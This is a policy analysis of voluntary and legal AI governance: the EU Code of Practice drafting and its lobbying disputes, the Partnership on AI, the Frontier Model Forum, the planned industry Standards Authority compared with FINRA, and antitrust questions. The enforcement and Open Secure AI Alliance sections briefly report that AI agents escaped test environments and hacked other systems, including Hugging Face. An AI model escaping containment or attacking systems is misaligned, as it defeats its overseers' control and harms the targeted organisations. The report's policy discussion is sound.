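In most of the cases so far, companies wrote the rules and decided which outsiders to listen to. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, was drafted by thirteen independent experts between September 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand people could comment, and the Code is backed by a law. But signing is voluntary, which gave the largest developers strong influence over the drafting. Until March 2025, the draft included discrimination among the risks that every signatory would have to assess. The experts then removed it, as Google and Microsoft had wanted.

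### A voluntary way to follow the law

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It leaves most of the practical details open, and the Code fills them in with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

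Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must still comply, but have to show it by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. However, according to the first two drafts, following the Code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance.

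Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must also give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Signatories can change a framework, but they must explain how and why in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. Google DeepMind gave readers no explanation when it made its framework vaguer in version 3.0, but the Code requires Google to give the AI Office one.

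### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs to run four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. It selected them for their expertise and independence (including no financial interest in the outcome) and for a balance of gender and geography. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report.

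An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew another 354. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that about 1,000 participants could give feedback through workshops and plenary sessions. The chairs held separate workshops for the companies that build the models.

The first draft appeared in November 2024, the second in December and the third on 11 March 2025. The experts missed their deadline of 2 May, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July.

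In the second draft of the Code, the experts suggested numerical targets, such as defining an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks a company identifies. They dropped these targets from the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told participants not to expect them in the final version.

### Discrimination leaves the list

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of its reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Those who wanted discrimination on the compulsory list could cite the mention of fundamental rights, while their opponents could cite the requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced models' capabilities.

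| Version | Compulsory risks | Discrimination | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Six | Compulsory | An open question for participants |
| Second draft | Five | Compulsory, except for deliberate misuse | Signatories must consider them |
| Third draft | Four | Optional | Optional |
| Final text | Four | Signatories must consider it and may then rule it out | The same |

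The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that developers would have to address: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced these to five by merging automated research into loss of control. It also added a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy and sexual images.

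Companies could now try to move the risks they didn't want to assess into the new category. Google and Microsoft argued in confidential lobbying papers that discrimination belonged there. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that they used identical wording, which suggests that they had coordinated. The third draft made assessing discrimination optional. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* lists the four risks that companies still had to assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

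The experts' stated reason was that other parts of the AI Act, and laws on data protection and online platforms, would deal with these risks better. The digital rights group CDT quotes this explanation in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) and replies that existing laws don't cover the risks that arise from general-purpose models themselves.

The experts had a reasonable case for software that a single organisation uses to make decisions. A bank knows who applies for its loans and can check whether its software treats them fairly, while the developer of the underlying model may not know the software exists. The case is weaker when many organisations rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 firms build hiring tools on one model, each tool screens 500 applicants with foreign names a year, and the model wrongly rejects 2% of them. The model would wrongly reject 10,000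 people a year, but each firm would see only ten of those rejections and might never notice a pattern. The developer is in the best position to find the problem. The experts had made much the same point in the second draft, warning that a model could pass discriminatory patterns on to many applications.

The sexualised images that Grok posted on X several months later are a good test of the "other laws" argument. The Commission could use the Digital Services Act, but it opened proceedings only after Grok had posted millions of the images. It had also abandoned another law that might have filled the gap, a proposed AI liability directive that would have helped consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI.

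Whether discrimination is "specific" to the most advanced models is harder to settle. A weak model can be just as prejudiced as a strong one, which supports Google and Microsoft's position. But CDT cites research in which larger models understood an American dialect better than smaller ones without being less biased against its speakers. If greater ability doesn't reduce the bias and leads more employers to trust the model with decisions, the most advanced models could do the most harm.

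Several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested against the third draft. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, they said they had never intended to make it voluntary for companies to address risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They are a good source on their own intentions, but they had also agreed to a definition that included the word "specific". *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), sent by campaign groups, objected to the downgrading of risks from sexual images as well as risks to fundamental rights.

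### What a signatory has to assess now

The experts partly reversed their approach in the final text. The English version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out how a company decides which risks to assess.

1. The company lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It has to draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, public mental health, and sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented.
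2. It looks at the nature and likely sources of each risk.
3. It decides which of them are systemic under the Act's definition, which also requires that the impact can spread widely through the products built on the model.
4. It adds the four compulsory risks, whatever it decided about the others.

Companies could arguably ignore discrimination under the third draft. They must now consider it, though they can still rule it out. Faked sexual images would probably fail the third step, because people could make them with much simpler tools. Emotional dependence on chatbots is more likely to pass, because fluent, attentive conversation is a large part of what makes a chatbot easy to depend on, and the most advanced models are usually the best at it. The Code may therefore require OpenAI to consider a risk that its Preparedness Framework leaves out.

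The company must describe this process to the AI Office, which could object if the reasoning is poor. The public sees only summaries of companies' frameworks and model reports, which companies publish only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The rules on serious incidents cover more harms than the list of four compulsory risks does. If a signatory's model directly or indirectly leads to someone's death, the company must report it within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. For serious harm to mental or physical health, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, it has fifteen days. The report must identify the victim or the affected group. If a chatbot contributed to the suicide of a teenager in France, for example, the company would have to report it to a regulator, even though suicide isn't one of the four compulsory risks. Such reports could help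 prevent other deaths if the AI Office acts on the pattern.

The compulsory list also helps to explain why xAI and OpenAI both added harmful manipulation to their published rules in 2026.

### The complaint about unequal access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, published an investigation of the code's drafting in April 2025. They drew on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, and concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" throughout.

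The main evidence was that model providers had separate workshops, where they could talk directly to the chairs. Fifteen of the companies reportedly invited, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. About 350 other organisations, including human rights groups and small businesses, could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that these other participants never received the minutes, despite a promise to share them.

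In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online platform and voted on them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, though they could react with emojis. Some had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council didn't have a list of the other participants, so she copied names from the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

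Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest, of the free-expression group Article 19, said that by then the organisers were telling them to expect only minor changes. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

Kroet reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. The claim about equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own documents. In the second draft, the chairs list provider workshops as part of the process, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) also refers to dedicated sessions for providers.

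The Commission could have defended the workshops instead of denying the difference. Developers know which tests are feasible and are unlikely to discuss their security weaknesses in front of hundreds of people. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society. None of this explains why civil society had to wait until the end for its own session or couldn't see the minutes of the other sessions.

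The chairs don't appear to have answered the complaint directly. In a statement published with the final chapter, the chairs responsible for it wrote that they had used feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. Some participants were happier with the chairs than the two campaign groups were. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), praised the chairs' openness and was grateful for the civil society workshop.

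In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting. EU officials rejected claims that they had watered down the Code under industry pressure, according to the newspaper Dawn.

The other complaint concerned the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the two campaign groups took it to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award while it was working on the Code. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could therefore have done real harm, though there is no public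 evidence of one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. It isn't clear what came of the complaint.

### Did anyone's input change the text?

The experts removed discrimination from the compulsory list after Google and Microsoft asked them to, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the companies caused the change. The experts may have reached the same view from the definition in the Act. They later restored part of what they had removed, after civil society groups protested, but that timing doesn't prove that the protests were the cause either. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS called the final version more balanced than the drafts but thought that the experts had still put industry's interests first.

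On the five-step scale, both the companies and the campaigners were only consulted, because the experts wrote the text. But the companies had power that the scale doesn't capture, because the Code needed their signatures. Meta's top lobbyist said that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. One civil society representative told the campaigners that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies refused to sign. The only threat civil society groups could make was to leave, and the drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders did.

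Authors did a little better on complaints. The first draft only encouraged companies to set up a contact point for complaints about copyright. The final Code requires one and requires companies to handle complaints fairly and efficiently, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But the experts weakened other protections for authors, such as the checks on data that companies obtain from others. The safety chapter offers less to a woman whose photograph someone has used a model to turn into a fake nude. Companies have to tell outsiders about channels for reporting serious incidents only "if available".

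### Who signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers has signed.

Meta's lobbyists had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and the drafters made several of the changes that the big companies wanted, but Meta still didn't sign. The drafters therefore weakened the text somewhat without getting everything they had presumably hoped for in return.

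The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. At its third meeting, the taskforce discussed how companies should forecast dangerous capabilities and identify harmful manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Decisions about which scenarios count could matter as much as the Code's wording. Campaign groups can't sign the Code, and they don't appear to have an equivalent body.

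### Asking the people affected

In the safety chapter's opening principles, signatories recognise the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives of civil society" in understanding what their models do. The detailed measures are less demanding. A company gathering background information about a risk can choose from eight kinds of method. One is interviews, surveys or community consultations on how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. Others include web searches and literature reviews. xAI's current framework repeats this list.

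After release, a company must keep monitoring its model and consider eleven example methods for doing so. These include "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders", along with bug bounties and tracking social media. A company could probably comply without talking to a teenager or a victim of faked images. The AI Office might still object if a company studied manipulation only through web searches, because the depth of the research has to suit the risk.

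The framework must also explain whether, and by what process, input from outsiders, including governments, influences the company's decisions to develop or release a model. As under paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, a company can answer that outside input has no influence. But under the Code the answer goes to a regulator, and the company must address the question again in its report on each model.

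The Code gives technical outsiders much firmer guarantees. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These commitments go substantially further than any in the twelve company frameworks. A university laboratory would benefit far more than a parents' group, which could use the access only if it had someone to run the tests.

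### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, it has to wait until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

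As far as is publicly known, no fine or court ruling has yet tested the Code, but one may soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research of this kind. The Code assumes that companies manage risks during development too, and gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so if the exemption applies, it would presumably protect the companies.

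These investigations would test the Code on cyberattacks and loss of control, where its requirements are clearest, but would reveal little about how it works for discrimination or sexual images. To find that out, the AI Office would have to challenge a company that had considered such a risk and ruled it out. It would also need enough staff to read the reports closely. When the chairs finished the safety chapter, they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that hundreds of models could soon cross the Act's computing threshold.

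## The Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority

Campaign groups could comment on the EU's Code but did not draft it. They had seats on the founding board of the Partnership on AI, which technology companies set up in 2016. By contrast, member companies govern the industry's later Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, whose board is not yet settled.

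| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2016 | 2023 | Target: late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Who holds the seats | Companies, nonprofits and academics | Member companies | Undecided |
| Main concerns | Broad, including labour and fairness | Large-scale risks to public safety and security | Dangerous capabilities, incidents and audits |
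| Power over companies | None | Little beyond what members agree | Undecided |

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership, and Apple joined a few months later. They promised corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on the board. The first independent directors included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts branch, Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit. Amodei now runs one of the largest AI companies, so directors who come from nonprofits don't necessarily stay independent of the industry.

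These directors had votes, but only over the Partnership itself. It publishes research and voluntary guidance, and members can ignore both.

The Partnership's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) covers harms that most safety frameworks leave out. It asks developers to source data labelling responsibly and disclose environmental impacts, as well as test for dangerous abilities. It recommends more precautions for more capable models and for wider releases. The Partnership's earlier *Making AI Inclusive* (2022) treats taking part in a consultation as labour that deserves recognition, and advises organisers to address the difference in power between a company and the people it consults. To follow that advice, a company would have to do more than survey people and then make the decision itself.

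DeepMind is the one good example of a developer influenced by the Partnership. After the Partnership published recommendations on data labelling in 2021, the two worked together on rules for DeepMind's own projects. These included paying workers more than the local living wage, running a pilot before the main task, and giving workers a regular way to communicate with the researchers. The rules directly concern one of the four affected communities, but neither organisation appears to have published how much pay rose.

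The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership in October 2020. It said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen membership change companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted to ban facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to endorse because some of its members had sold facial recognition software. Access Now had no sanction available except leaving, and the Partnership continued to operate after it left.

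### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members must be companies that develop frontier models, and they fund the Forum and run its board. At the launch, the founders promised an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds, but the advisers would have had no vote.

The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole* reports that the four founders and several philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to a fund for independent safety research. The Forum's first technical paper was about red teaming, and later ones cover subjects such as biological risk, capability thresholds and outside assessments. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could be very useful because,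 if one company finds a trick that gets past its biology filters, its rivals can check whether the same trick works on theirs before a criminal does.

The Forum concentrates on significant risks to public safety and national security. It largely leaves out emotional dependence, sexualised images and data workers' pay. The Partnership covers some of the same topics as the safety frameworks, but also others.

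The nonprofits' seats probably explain part of this difference. But companies also endorse broad guidance more easily when nobody will enforce it, and the Partnership had less power over its members than a trade association would have over firms that depended on it. A fair test would require a body with real power and outsiders on its board, and frontier AI doesn't have one yet.

### Hassabis's proposal

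In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a more powerful body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

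The planned Standards Authority would define "frontier" by scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks and exempt every model below the threshold, including most of those from start-ups and universities. The developers would help write the first tests. Later, the authority would build its own and keep some secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. Industry would provide most of the money because large-scale testing needs scarce experts and a lot of computing power.

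The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and attempts by AI agents to deceive people or bypass their safeguards. Hassabis also wants the body to check that developers watermark AI-generated images. A watermark could help a woman prove that a nude picture of her is fake, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making or sharing it.

In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a board with an independent majority. It would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Computer scientists with no ties to the labs could make up that majority, so the board still might not include anyone who could speak for teenagers or data workers.

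Hassabis writes that technologists alone should not resolve the deeper economic and philosophical questions about AI. But the proposal treats testing as a technical matter, even though setting any pass mark means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

The companies had a reason to want such a body. In June, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating without an established procedure. Predictable tests would probably have been easier to deal with. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the proposal, The Information reported.

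### The stalled executive order

The White House considered something similar. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, describes a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen a draft executive order that the administration then circulated.

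The order went no further. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk each spoke to President Trump against an industry-funded regulator. They questioned who would run it and feared that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

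The White House reportedly told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved. If so, it gave Meta and Nvidia something close to a veto over federal supervision, because an objection from either would prevent industry agreement. Three executives could also complain directly to the president. No affected community has comparable influence over the plan, including the parents suing OpenAI, who have to wait for the courts.

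### What the Authority would do

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the talks began before 12 September, when Amodei called on companies to coordinate their safety work.

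Almost everything more specific comes from people who spoke anonymously for The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. They gave the tentative name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and the launch target of late 2026 or early 2027. The fullest summary is by 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which lists four functions:

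- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- defining what the labs' existing voluntary commitments require in practice
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

Defining the commitments could be especially valuable, because each company currently sets its own threshold under the Seoul text. A shared definition would make it harder for a developer to loosen its rules quietly. But it could leave the public no safer if the three founders chose a definition that all their current models already met.

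The working group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, for chief executive. Its shortlist for chair reportedly included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers.

It is unclear how serious these discussions were. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 says the companies had not formally approached everyone on the list, and that some candidates might no longer be under consideration.

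Barnes and Christiano know as much about testing frontier models as almost anyone, but their appointments would need clear rules on conflicts of interest. The Authority would set qualifications for auditors, and METR could be one of those auditors. Christiano is a director of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI, the US government's testing centre, whose work the Authority might duplicate. So few people have experience evaluating frontier models that excluding everyone with such ties would leave hardly anyone to appoint. None of the six people on the reported list is known mainly for representing users, workers or victims of AI.

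The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do enough testing and wanted the Authority to run additional evaluations, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The Authority's membership and the definition of a frontier model were also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first round of evaluations, but could later if their models became capable enough. Nobody has set out any enforcement powers, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

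At least one report in October said the Authority had already launched, but this appears to be wrong, because none of the three companies seems to have announced a launch, a board or a list of members. On 1 December, OpenAI and Anthropic were still calling, in separate posts, for shared industry standards, according to El Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Three days later, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to Buckingham Palace for the launch of a different set of principles. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August to spend more time on policy, as the most prominent backer of these principles in technology.

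### How FINRA works

The companies say they are copying FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Industry pays for FINRA and helps govern it, but most of its power comes from the government.

FINRA's legal basis is a 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act that lets brokers form an association, register it with the SEC and regulate themselves through it. FINRA took its present form in 2007. A firm that sells securities to the public normally has to belong, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. Members can't escape a strict rule by resigning, whereas a company could leave a voluntary AI body to avoid one.

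The SEC inspects FINRA, must approve most changes to its rules, and can change those rules itself. It normally publishes proposed changes for public comment before deciding on them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it found that a private body probably couldn't hold that much power without a government check. An AI body that could keep a company out of the American market would face similar legal questions.

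FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities. A public governor can qualify by having no material business ties to brokers, and doesn't have to represent small investors.

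Even so, FINRA can order a firm to compensate customers it has harmed. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. Robinhood had given customers false or misleading information, including wrong account balances. FINRA's announcement mentioned a customer who had died by suicide and left a note expressing confusion about his account. A few years later, families accused chatbot companies of contributing to their children's deaths, but no industry body had the power to investigate or order compensation.

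| Feature | FINRA | Planned Authority, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry funding | Yes | Likely; no published budget |
| Common standards | Yes | Planned |
| Basis in law | Securities Exchange Act | None |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None at first |
| Compulsory membership | Yes, for most brokers | No law requires it; membership rules open |
| Majority of public or independent seats | Yes | In Hassabis's proposal; undecided |
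| Inspection of members | Yes | Own testing under discussion |
| Fines and expulsion | Yes | Open |
| Public comment on rules | Yes | Not in the reported plan |
| Compensation for people harmed | Restitution and arbitration | Not in the reported plan |

The Authority would therefore start out funded like FINRA and writing rules like FINRA, but without the supervisor that makes FINRA's rules hard to ignore. With three equal funders, it would lose a third of its budget if one left, so each could credibly threaten to leave over a decision it disliked. An independent board might still vote for the decision, but the Authority would need reserves or outside money to withstand the loss.

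Council on Foreign Relations experts propose a stricter separation, in which only money from outside the industry would fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. They compare industry-funded evaluators to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. This would address the funding problem, but a neutral funder would still have to decide whose idea of safety to pay for.

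### Cartels and antitrust

Aidan Gomez of Cohere made the cartel accusation two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan. A cartel normally restricts supply to keep prices high. A standards body could have a similar effect by making it expensive to compete, even if no one mentioned prices.

If testing and paperwork cost $10 million for each new model, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 10%. Hassabis's exemption protects the smaller company only until its model reaches the frontier, which is also when it becomes a competitive threat to the founders. The Authority could reduce the smaller company's disadvantage by charging fees in proportion to revenue and letting smaller developers help choose the tests.

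A standard based on fixes and monitoring would also be much harder for open-model developers to meet. Hassabis wants labs to fix critical weaknesses that emerge after release. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do this quickly, but one that has published the weights can't change the copies other people have downloaded. Such a standard could still be fair, because being unable to recall a dangerous model is a real risk. But the three founders mainly sell access to closed models, and they would gain if the Authority exaggerated that risk.

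American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If three labs agreed to hold back their next models for two months, a court might see a restriction on competition even if their motive was safety. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs can coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He said this could look like "moat digging", meaning building an advantage that keeps competitors out.

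Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but a ban on all coordination would also stop labs from agreeing to wait for better safeguards. Agreements on how to report incidents are much less open to abuse than agreements on release dates, so a waiver could cover incident reporting and require a regulator's approval for agreements on release dates.

The stalled executive order also affects the Authority's position under antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to commission rates that the exchange had fixed under SEC supervision. Without a federal supervisor, the Authority couldn't rely on this protection. A 2004 law limits antitrust damages against standards organisations, but it requires openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, and it doesn't protect the companies that take part. The founders therefore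 have a legal as well as an ethical reason to let other people in.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Some companies outside the plan have been building a rival, the Open Secure AI Alliance. It launched on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 within days, including Intel, Visa and BlackRock. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

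Its first proposal, Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is a confidential channel through which organisations could report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The Alliance would notify those affected, look for recurring failures and recommend changes. The channel overlaps heavily with the incident reporting planned for the Authority. If companies could choose the more lenient one, two systems would be worse than one, though a competing system might also expose gaps that three founders would prefer to leave alone.

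Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face earlier that month, so a victim of an AI incident helped to write the rules for reporting future incidents. Victims almost never do this elsewhere in frontier AI. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own engineers and many business partners in the Alliance, and a teenager or a data worker would find it much harder to take part.

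The Alliance took public comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Anyone could comment in principle, but the site suits security engineers far better than a hospital patient whose records an agent has leaked, and commenters get no vote. The Alliance also has commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, and its chief executive was one of the three people who reportedly helped to stall the federal plan.

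### Civil society's missing seats

No account of the Authority so far describes a place for consumer groups, trade unions, child-safety organisations or residents near data centres. Its founders may add them later, and confidential early talks are normal when companies start an organisation. But the first members usually write the constitution, and groups that join later have to persuade them to give up some of their votes.

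The Authority's reported functions would also affect people who have no seat on it. A broad definition of a safety incident might require a developer to report the death of a teenager after months of conversations with a chatbot, while a definition limited to cyberattacks and escaped agents would not. The EU's Code already requires signatories to report deaths to which their models contributed, so the Authority's founders couldn't plausibly argue that a broader rule is impossible.

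The Council on Foreign Relations experts argue that the public won't trust a body that measures what companies and security agencies fear while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. They also point out that tests of dangerous models could produce secrets of national importance, which would make the body a target for spies. This is a good reason to restrict access to some results, but not to keep secret who sits on the board, which harms count as incidents or how much risk a model can pose and still pass.

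### Acting before the law does

The best defence of the plan is that a modest body next year could prevent more harm than an excellent law several years from now. Robert Trager, an expert on AI governance at Oxford, makes much the same case for speed, though for a standards organisation that, unlike the Authority, would be international. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), he sees little hope that the United States and China will soon agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, and considers such an organisation the realistic option in the near term.

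thezvi, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, also thinks a FINRA for AI would be far better than nothing, but that it would need the equivalent of an SEC above it. The post quotes more severe critics. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that Hassabis has no plan for what to do once tests show that a model is dangerous. This is a little unfair to the compulsory stage of the proposal, in which a model that failed could not go on the American market, but it is a serious problem for the voluntary stage.

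Eli Tyre asks in the same post whether a company could avoid the process by using a powerful model internally and never releasing it. The question is pressing because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so a 30-day review before release could have come too late. The Authority's reporting rules might cover such models, but whoever drafts the rules would have to include them explicitly.

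The Authority could also make legislation less likely by giving politicians an excuse to wait. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public concern without solving the underlying problem. Anthropic, at least, is not asking Congress to wait. Amodei says that only law can ensure that every company complies, and that voluntary steps, including those in the September accord, are not enough.

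The argument for speed therefore supports starting the Authority, but not every feature of the reported plan. Common rules for reporting incidents could begin with three companies and spread to others. The power to decide which models may be sold should probably wait until there is a public supervisor. Reserving a few votes for people nominated by patient groups, unions and child-safety organisations would hardly delay the launch, and it would be easiest to do now, before the seats are filled.

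## The White House Accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

In the autumn of 2026, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still planning the Standards Authority, AI companies backed three other voluntary pledges: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September), the Paris Call for AI safety and security (9 November) and the Dumfries House Principles (4 December). No organisation representing people harmed by AI is known to have helped write any of them.

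| Company | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House launch |
|---|---|---|---|
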